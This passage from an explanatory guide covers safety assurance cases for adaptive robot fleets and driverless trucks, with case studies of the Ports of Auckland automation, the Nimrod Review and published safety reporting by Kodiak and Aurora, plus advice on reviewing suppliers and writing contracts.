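*ACCESS* shows how the connection can work in software. Engineers choose which items of evidence in the case should depend on live data and attach a rule to each. A program then checks sensor readings against the rules at regular intervals. For the underwater vehicle, the rule checks that an obstacle's reported position and speed are plausible, e.g. no more than 50 metres away in either horizontal direction and no deeper than 10 metres. The software evaluates the case every 50 milliseconds. If a reading is out of range, the part of the case that depends on it becomes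 invalid.

The evaluation reports whether the case is valid but never controls the vehicle. The vehicle's own software can consult the result and move to a safe state. A bug in the assurance software therefore can't steer the vehicle, but a breach also has no effect unless somebody has designed and tested a response.

The example rule can pass when sensor data is missing or wrong, which a warehouse should avoid. Before the vehicle starts, all the obstacle readings in the model are zero, and zero is within every permitted range, so the rule would pass even if no data ever arrived. It would also pass if a sensor were stuck at 20 metres. A better rule would also check that the reading is recent and that it changes when the vehicle moves.

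The live part ran on simulated data because the vehicle was not ready for operational trials. Evaluation was also too slow. A model with 109 elements took 0.1 seconds to evaluate, twice the 50-millisecond interval, and one with 5,689 elements took 4.1 seconds. A large case would therefore need a small live part that software can evaluate separately.

In a comparison of the work involved, three engineers each built cases for the same two subsystems, one working by hand, one with general modelling tools and one with the *ACCESS* tool. The power supply case took them 505, 262 and 87 minutes respectively, and the handmade version could not use live data. Because only one engineer used each method, some of the difference in time may come from the engineers.

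Nobody has yet shown that such a case works over years of commercial logistics. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* observes that practical applications "remain scarce". In 2023, Denney, Menzies and Pai still described extending safety cases to operational updates as ongoing work. Abeywickrama and colleagues have not yet built the monitors they plan for their framework. For now, an operator can get much of the benefit by keeping a list of indicators, each linked to a numbered claim, and having people review it every week.

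### Responding to a breach

The operator has six main responses. Their order depends on the event, and contact with a person means stopping first.

1. Restrict. A supervisor lowers a speed limit, closes an aisle or withdraws some robots. This needs no diagnosis, so it can happen within minutes.
2. Freeze adaptation. The fleet manager stops choosing new settings, and the weekly job stops training new models on records from the faulty period. A freeze can lock in the very setting that caused the breach, so the operator should first switch to a configuration that is safe everywhere.
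3. Roll back. This helps only if the trouble began with a release and the older version still suits the site.
4. Stop. The robots halt clear of the escape routes if a protective function may have failed, or if nobody can tell whether it has.
5. Investigate. Engineers save the logs before anyone restarts or updates a machine, and make any reports that the law requires. They then ask which claims the event contradicts.
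6. Revise the argument. The safety manager allows normal service again only when the case explains why the affected claims are true.

Suppose the weekly alarm sounds after eight precursor events. The safety manager limits robots near pickers to 0.5 metres per second and freezes adaptation. An engineer finds that six of the eight happened at the same end of one aisle. With 20 aisle ends, such a cluster would almost never occur by chance. The badge reader there had been missing about one entry in four, so the fleet manager kept treating the aisle as empty and sending robots in at full speed.

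Rolling back the congestion model would not have helped here. Replacing the reader removes the immediate cause, but the argument still relies on one device to detect a picker entering. The revised case might require a second, independent sensor at each entrance, with an alarm when the two disagree.

A change like this can make many others necessary, which *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* calls a "ripple effect". The second sensor would affect the evidence for Claim 4, the tests of the emergency stop under Claim 5 and the maintenance schedule. Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest sorting the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and renewing the evidence only for the last two.

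*Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) summarises the traditional view that an argument was invalid from the start if it needs updating after operation begins. That is often fair, as it was for the warehouse, which depended on a single badge reader from its first day. But an argument can also become wrong because the site changes, and a company that treats every revision as an admission of failure gives its engineers a reason not to propose any.

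### The suspension at Ports of Auckland

Ports of Auckland, in New Zealand, tried to automate part of a working container terminal with 27 driverless straddle carriers, tall machines of about 70 tonnes each that lift a container between their legs.

In November 2020, one of the 27 automated machines at Auckland's port went straight ahead instead of turning left, crossed a low wall and hit a container. According to RNZ's *Automation flaw at Auckland port causes another setback*, the control system had become overloaded. The port stopped all the machines, notified the safety regulator, updated the software and began testing it. Its spokesman said people had not been in danger, because a separately tested geofence on a different system would stop any machine from leaving the enclosure. He also said the event was roughly what the port expected at that stage of testing.

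Auckland Council, which owns the port, had already commissioned a safety review after two deaths there since 2017. CHASNZ's *Ports of Auckland Independent Health and Safety Review* praised the project's approach and found that it had several safety controls. But it concluded that the project was "unable to make a robust safety case" for developing and operating the machines. In April 2021 the council asked to see a completed safety assurance framework before the full rollout, the NZ Herald reported.

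At about 3 a.m. on 17 June 2021, a software fault caused a carrier to hit a stacked container with the container it was carrying. Port Technology International's *Ports of Auckland suspends automated operations* (2021) quotes the port as explaining that the geofence had again protected people, but that it believed a repeat could put someone at risk. The port returned to manual operation and kept a smaller automated area for testing.

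The port later announced a restart in four stages, with milestones for safety, reliability, productivity and readiness, according to Port Technology International's *Ports of Auckland unveils plans to complete automation upgrade*. The automation never reached full service. RNZ's *Ports of Auckland scraps $65m automation project* (2022) reports that the port abandoned the project in June 2022 after spending NZ$65 million, saying it could not tell how long the remaining work would take or what it would cost.

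The port responded well in several ways. It stopped the whole fleet because all the carriers could have the same fault, and it had an independent layer of protection. In June it also treated an incident without injuries as a reason to doubt its safety measures.

Without a safety case, the port had no agreed way to tell an ordinary testing fault from evidence that the machines were unsafe. Suppose a case had included the claim that no carrier leaves its planned path, and a single violation was enough to reopen that claim. After the November crash, the port would have needed to show why path control was reliable again, as well as test the new software. This might not have prevented the June collision. The published accounts don't establish whether the two faults had a common cause.

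ITF's *Lessons in Failure Automation at the Port of Auckland*, a report by an international federation of transport unions, cites an independent review by the infrastructure expert Mark Binns. He found that the project had changed vital test criteria, which made the acceptance tests easier to pass, and he could not discover why. The federation is a critic of port automation, but the port's own board commissioned the review. An operator should treat any change to a threshold as a change to the assurance case, with a written reason and the safety manager's approval.

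### Alarm fatigue

People stop responding to alarms that are usually false. Suppose the rate of precursor events is three times the limit in one week out of 200 and exactly at the limit in the others. About 22% of alarms would be genuine if the alarm were set at seven events, but only about 5% if it were set at five.

This problem grows with the number of indicators. Forty indicators that each raised one false alarm every two years would produce about 20 a year, which a safety team can investigate properly. At the more sensitive setting, they would produce more than 170 a year.

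The operator should reserve alarms for events that need somebody to act, and put everything else in a weekly review. It can also measure how quickly supervisors close alarms. If they close most of them within a few seconds, they are probably not reading them. Raising the alarm threshold may be right, but only if the assurance case still holds with slower detection. If one sensor causes most of the false alarms, repairing it is better than raising the threshold.

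### Workarounds and missing reports

Staff also work around protective measures that get in their way. At Ports of Auckland, CHASNZ found that some drivers of manual straddle carriers were probably knotting seatbelts that didn't fit and removing headrests. Night-shift workers said practice at night could differ from the training, particularly in high-risk work such as securing containers. An observer who visited only by day could have missed these differences.

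In the illustrative warehouse, a red light keeps pickers out of an aisle until enough robots have left. If each wait lasts 40 seconds and a picker enters 60 times a shift, the picker loses 40 minutes. Under pressure to fill orders, some pickers will walk in on red or follow a colleague in on the colleague's badge. More training is unlikely to stop them, but reducing the number of robots in the busiest aisles would shorten the wait and remove their reason for doing it.

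The operator will hear about such habits only if people are willing to report them. CHASNZ concluded that the port's incident records might be incomplete. Workers found the reporting system hard to use, some reports to supervisors never reached it, and some workers believed that managers saw people who raised problems as troublemakers. Near-miss reports, like sensor events, can therefore fall because the means of recording them has failed. The operator can check by comparing the two. If the robots log 20 close approaches in an aisle over several months and the pickers there report none, someone should ask the pickers why, on both the day and night shifts.

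## How an operator judges a supplier's case

An operator needs its own reasons to believe an assurance case, because the supplier that wrote it usually wants to sell the system. A small team can't recheck hundreds of pages, but it can test the parts most likely to be wrong for its site.

### A review in five steps

1. Match the claim to the site. Before opening the case, the operator writes down its own numbers of robots and people, loads, floor conditions and seasonal peaks, and then compares them with the supplier's. Suppose the supplier wrote its case for a customer with 120 robots and 30 pickers. At a site with 200 robots and 60 pickers, the braking tests still count but the traffic simulations don't.
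2. List the assumptions that the operator must keep true. Suppliers often scatter them through context notes and appendices. Each one needs a person responsible for it and a way to check it. If contractors regularly enter the aisles without badges and the operator can't stop them, the software can't know when an aisle is empty.
3. Follow two or three critical claims down to the raw evidence. At least one should be a claim whose failure could kill someone, and one should depend on adaptation. The operator should choose them without warning, so that the supplier can't prepare.
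4. Look for defeaters. People who know the floor, including pickers from the night shift, list ways in which each critical claim could be wrong. The operator checks whether the case answers them and asks for the supplier's own list. If the supplier has none, probably nobody looked.
5. Accept the case, accept it with conditions or refuse it, and record who decided and why.

Tracing a claim to its evidence takes the longest, because the operator has to check the raw results in case the summary leaves out ones that matter. Suppose the supplier reports that a loaded robot moving at 1.0 metre a second stopped in 0.73 metres on average over 30 tests. The raw log contains 34 tests. An engineer excluded four in which the wheels slipped on a dusty patch and the robot braked at only 0.4 metres per second squared. At that rate, the robot and a picker walking towards it would together cover 5.7 metres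 before the robot stopped, but its sensor reaches only 3 metres. Excluding those tests is reasonable if the operator can keep the floor free of dust, but then a clean floor is an assumption that belongs on the list from step 2.

Aurora distinguishes product evidence, such as test plans and results, from process evidence, which shows that people produced those results with enough rigour, review and independence. In the braking example, the log is product evidence. The process evidence would include the rule for excluding tests and the date it was written, because a rule written after the wheels had slipped would be very weak evidence.

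The decision might then look like this:

| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| The evidence fits this version and site, and every serious defeater has an answer | Accept |
| The detection trials took place in bright light, but the night shift works in dim light | Accept for the day shift only, until the supplier repeats the trials |
| The supplier won't show the raw braking results to anyone outside the company | Refuse |
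| Pallet trucks use the aisles, although the case assumes that people enter only on foot | Refuse until the operator reroutes the trucks or the supplier revises the case |

The operator should be able to enforce each condition itself. Each also needs an end date, or a temporary exception will become permanent.

### The Nimrod Review

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in flight, probably because fuel had reached a hot-air duct. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer BAE Systems, a Ministry of Defence project team and the technology company QinetiQ had worked on the fleet's safety case between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in his 2009 report. He concluded that a careful safety case would have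 identified the danger and prevented the loss.

Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they used the case to document a conclusion they already held. Tim Kelly, one of the developers of GSN, had described a similar habit in 2008 as the "apologetic" safety case, in which engineers look for reasons why a known weakness is acceptable because a redesign would cost too much. An operator can test for this by asking what the supplier changed in the design as a result of writing the case. If nothing changed, the supplier probably wrote the case too late or after deciding that the system was safe.

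Part of the 30-year record was also evidence about a differently equipped aircraft, because the Nimrod had no equipment for refuelling in flight until 1982. A supplier makes the same mistake if it cites a million robot-hours from before it changed the sensor.

Missing hazards are harder to notice because nothing in the diagram marks their absence. The operator can look for them by comparing the supplier's hazard list with accidents elsewhere. The Ocado fires, for example, show that a warehouse case is incomplete if it covers collisions but not chargers, sprinklers or blocked exits.

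Paperwork had also replaced analysis. BAE Systems left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified, while its customer believed the work was complete. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the sign-off without having read BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases" and make them short, easy to understand and written by people who know the system. An operator could ask for a ten-page summary that a shift supervisor can follow, and have the supplier's engineers explain it in person.

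### Leveson's criticism and the replies

Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer behind the hazard analysis method STPA, argued in 2011 that bad practice isn't the only problem with safety cases. People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and discount evidence that it isn't, which psychologists call confirmation bias. She thought engineers should instead try to show how the system could be unsafe, early enough to change the design. She also objected that regulators were adopting safety cases despite very little evidence that they work.

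Defenders largely accept the point about bias. John Rushby, a computer scientist who reviewed the debate in 2015, saw the remedy as actively searching for defeaters and reviewing the case sceptically. Defenders also point out that the alternatives rely on arguments too. A company that follows a standard depends on the reasoning of the committee behind it. That reasoning is often unwritten, whereas a reviewer can challenge an explicit argument step by step.

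This is a good reply if somebody does attack the argument. But a supplier pays its engineers to finish the case, and they would be under the same pressure to finish if they did the hazard analysis that Leveson prefers. The operator therefore shouldn't leave the search for defeaters to the supplier.

### Do assurance cases improve safety?

There is little direct evidence that assurance cases deliver the benefits claimed for them. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill reviewed the evidence for NASA in 2017, using more than 50 publications and interviews with nearly a dozen practitioners. They identified seven claimed benefits and gave the evidence for and against each, but much of the support was experience and expert opinion. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006) found fallacies in published safety arguments, so a structured format doesn't guarantee sound reasoning.

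Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations since the early 1990s, after 167 people died on the Piper Alpha platform. Serious gas leaks later became less common, but other regulations, equipment and management practices changed in the same period, so the safety cases may explain only part of the decline.

No study seems to have compared accident rates at similar sites with and without assurance cases. Such a study would be close to impossible for deaths because they are so rare. If the illustrative warehouse's limit of 0.0006 deaths a year were typical and assurance cases halved that rate, researchers would need nearly 80,000 warehouse-years in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A study of nonfatal injuries is feasible. At 4.5 serious injuries per site each year, a one-year study could detect a 20% reduction with about 80 warehouses in each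 group, or somewhat more if sites differ a lot.

Until someone does such a study, an operator has more reason to value a case that led to specific design changes than to value assurance cases in general.

### Defeaters and numbers in Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set out in 2020, makes the search for defeaters (doubts about the case) part of the case. Engineers investigate each defeater with a separate argument. If they refute it, they keep it in the record with the reason. If it holds, they change the system or the case, or openly accept it as a remaining risk. The case is ready when reviewers are confident that no unresolved doubt could change the decision.

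In the warehouse, a picker might object that robots can't see round the ends of the aisles. The supplier might answer that the robots slow to 0.5 metres a second there. The picker could then object that tall loads block the sensor's view at any speed. If the file includes this exchange, the operator can see what the supplier considered, which the final argument alone would not show.

Bloomfield and Rushby also weigh evidence by asking how likely the same result would be if the claim were false. Suppose a good detector passes a set of trials in bright light 99% of the time and a weak one passes 90% of the time. A reviewer who initially thought the detector was equally likely to be good or weak would be only 52% sure it was good after it passed. If the trials were instead held in dim light, where the good detector passes 95% of the time and the weak one 10%, the same reviewer would be 90% sure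 after a pass. The operator can ask this question about any test, even without exact figures.

People disagree more about whether to put a number on confidence in the whole case. Supporters of doing so want to compare cases and see where more evidence would help most. In a 2017 paper, Graydon and Holloway of NASA examined 12 proposed methods and found that every one could produce implausible results, often after small changes to its inventors' examples.

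Overall confidence in an argument depends heavily on how a method combines confidence in its claims. Suppose the warehouse argument needs all five of its claims, and reviewers are 99% sure of four and 50% sure of the other. The average is 89%, but the probability that all five are true can't exceed 50%. Adding up the doubts is safer than averaging. With 95% confidence in each of the five claims, the doubts total 25%, so the probability that all are true is at least 75%. Both methods leave out any claim the argument needs but doesn't include.

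Bloomfield and Rushby use probabilities only after reviewers have judged the argument logically sound. Practitioners seem to be even more cautious. Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19, who mostly relied on peer review, defeaters and checklists, and had concerns about numerical methods. An operator can reasonably use numbers to decide which claim to examine next, but should not accept a case because its score passed a threshold.

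### Kodiak's Autonomy Readiness Measure

Kodiak AI publishes an Autonomy Readiness Measure, the percentage of claims and evidence in a safety case that are "materially complete". For its highway case, it reported 84% in February 2026, 86% in April, 91% in July and 93% at the end of August. The measure had reached 99% by the November earnings call, according to *Kodiak AI Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (Wallace, 2026).

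The figure shows that Kodiak has a list of what it needs to prove and is working through it. A freight company can use the trend to decide when to train staff and prepare its terminals. Publishing a percentage below 100 is also more candid than the Nimrod handover, where the customer thought the work was done.

But the 99% figure measures how complete the case is, not how safe the truck is or how likely the claims are to be true. The published definition mentions no weighting, so a missing signature may count as much as an untested backup brake. Wallace reports that the work remaining in November included safety assessments, simulation validation, documentation, and verification of the primary and backup controls. If the backup controls failed verification, the truck might have no safe way to reach the shoulder after a fault, and the completed work would not make up for that.

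Kodiak also decides what counts as materially complete, as Heavy Duty Trucking notes. The measure rose nine percentage points in the six months to August and another six in the next two months. The faster rise may have come from several long tasks finishing together, or Kodiak may have become more willing to call an item complete, and the percentages alone don't show which.

Measuring a case by the percentage of items complete can discourage good work. Suppose a case has 1,000 items and 930 are complete. If engineers find a new hazard that needs 40 more items, the score drops from 93% to 89%, although the case has improved. A company that has promised investors a launch date will be reluctant to report that drop. The operator should ask how many items engineers added each month, as well as how many they finished.

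An operator should also ask whether a supplier's measure fell after a software update. Kodiak AI has separate measures for separate deployments, and its review of 2025 gave the industrial one as 100% and described a software update that autumn. If the update affected any evidence, the measure should have fallen until engineers renewed that evidence.

Kodiak AI's probabilistic risk assessment is closer to what an operator needs. The company uses it to estimate the expected rate of collisions at different levels of severity and to identify the scenarios and failures that contribute most. The operator can compare such a rate with its own limit if it also sees the assumptions and the range of uncertainty.

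### What the truck developers publish and what outsiders checked

The US road safety agency, NHTSA, encourages developers to publish voluntary self-assessments. According to 中财网, Kodiak released one on 1 December 2026, its first since 2020. The document describes the risk assessment and a simulation tool called BreakPoint, which searches for potential hazards.

Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) is the fourth edition of the company's self-assessment. It explains how Aurora writes a separate safety case for each use and lists the operating conditions the company expected during 2025, including driving by day and night on roads with speed limits of 25 to 75 mph. Service began only by day and in good weather, so a buyer would need to know which conditions apply on the delivery date. Aurora has also published its framework of claims, so an outsider can look for missing claims, which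 isn't possible with Kodiak's percentage. The outsider still can't check whether the evidence supports the published claims.

Outside assessments differ greatly in what they cover. Nauto, which sells driver-monitoring systems to fleets, gave Kodiak's trucks 98 points out of 100, tying for the best score among more than 1,000 fleets, according to Kodiak AI's *Kodiak’s Self-Driving Trucks Achieve Top Score in Nauto Driver Safety Evaluation*. Part of the score rewards drivers for not using a phone or looking away from the road, and a computer gets those points automatically. The rest covers speeding, harsh braking, near-collisions and similar events. The score is some evidence about everyday driving but almost none about rare failures, and Kodiak is one of Nauto's customers.

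In two audits, TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, assessed how developers work rather than judging a particular vehicle. At Aurora, it audited the safety management system, according to Business Wire. At Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, it reviewed how the company writes, assesses and manages its safety case, and interviewed staff to see whether they follow the procedures (Waymo, 2025).

Edge Case, an American safety consultancy, spent three months reviewing Aurora's safety case itself. It checked the structure of the whole case and a sample of claims that it chose independently, and found the case well structured, in line with industry practice and actively maintained. This is the strongest outside check of the group, but the announcement doesn't give the size of the sample or list any weaknesses. If an assessor finds no faults in 60 randomly chosen claims, up to 5% of all the claims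 could still be faulty, at 95% confidence, which would be 50 claims in a case with 1,000.

Aurora hired Edge Case in the first quarter of 2026 and launched its second-generation trucks in July. A buyer of the new trucks should ask which hardware and software Edge Case's review covered.

Assessors also lack an agreed method. Waymo (2025) acknowledged that the industry had no consensus on how to build the case for deployment, and Wagner (2026), in *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, says systematic ways of evaluating safety cases are underdeveloped. Wagner's method compares the argument with cases that experts have reviewed, then rates the quality of the evidence. The comparison should help assessors find familiar omissions, but the older cases may also omit hazards specific to an adaptive fleet.

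### Confidential evidence and independent assessors

Suppliers have good reasons to protect source code and training data. An operator can often do without copies if its engineers may read the evidence at the supplier's office, or if an assessor reads it under a confidentiality agreement and reports to the operator. The operator must still have the hazard list, the assumptions it has to maintain, the open defeaters and the known incidents in its own files, because it can't protect its pickers from hazards the supplier hasn't disclosed.

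A buyer can judge an assessor's independence by asking who pays, who chooses the sample, who receives the full report, and what other ties exist between the companies. Edge Case chose its own sample, but Aurora paid for the review, and Aurora's chief executive sits on Edge Case's board. Edge Case says he has no part in selecting projects or influencing reports. That safeguard helps, but a buyer would have more reason to trust an assessor hired by buyers. Several operators of the same robot could share the cost.

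An independent assessor is useless unless it examines the case properly, as QinetiQ's part in the Nimrod safety case showed. The operator should ask what the assessor disagreed with and what the supplier changed as a result.

### Contract terms

The operator loses most of its bargaining power when it signs, so it should settle four subjects in the contract.

The supplier should announce each update in advance, list what it changes and deliver the revised parts of the assurance case. The operator should be able to refuse an update and keep a supported older version for a fixed period, perhaps six months. Urgent security fixes need an exception, because waiting can be more dangerous than installing them. After such a fix, the robots can run at 0.5 metres a second until the review is complete.

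The operator should have the right to complete logs in a format it can read without the supplier's software. The supplier should also report serious incidents at other customers' sites within a few days. Ten similar warehouses gain as much experience in one year as one warehouse does in ten, so an operator that hears only about its own events misses most of that experience.

Both companies need the right to stop the fleet, and the contract should specify who may restart it. Payment terms can undermine the right to stop the fleet. If the operator owes the full fee for days when the robots are stopped for safety, its managers will hesitate to stop them.

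Liability is the hardest subject to negotiate. A supplier may offer to pay for an accident only if every assumption in its case held at the time. If an appendix lists 80 assumptions, the operator will nearly always have broken one. A fairer contract releases the supplier only if the broken assumption contributed to the accident and the operator had agreed in writing to maintain it. The contract can't remove the operator's legal duties to its staff. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and doesn't let a manufacturer exclude its liability to injured people by contract. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026.

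A supplier can keep a promise to pay only if it has the money. Wallace reports that Kodiak ended September 2026 with $114 million in cash and marketable securities and expected to spend $42–44 million more than it took in during the following quarter. At that rate, the money would last about eight months without new funding. An operator that buys from a young company should therefore require liability insurance and have a third party hold the logs, the safety evidence and the last approved software in case the supplier fails.

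### Evidence to demand

Before the trial:

- the claim, operating conditions and permitted adaptation range for the exact versions that the supplier will deliver
- the hazard list, the open defeaters and the assumptions that the operator must maintain
- raw results for the critical claims, including failed and excluded tests
- the full report of any outside assessor
- a timed demonstration of the emergency stop and the return to the previous version

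Before full service:

- logs from the trial, with near misses, human interventions and hours spent near people
- braking, detection and network tests on the operator's own floor
- an explanation of every safety performance indicator that crossed its threshold
- a named owner for each assumption, and a written restriction for each item still open

Each year after that:

- a list of all changes to the system and the site, with the parts of the case that each one affected
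- event rates compared with the limits, and incidents from other customers' sites
- braking and sensor tests on the oldest robots
- a signed review of the reasoning by someone who did not write it, including one critical claim that nobody has yet followed down to the raw evidence
- proof that the supplier's insurance is still in force
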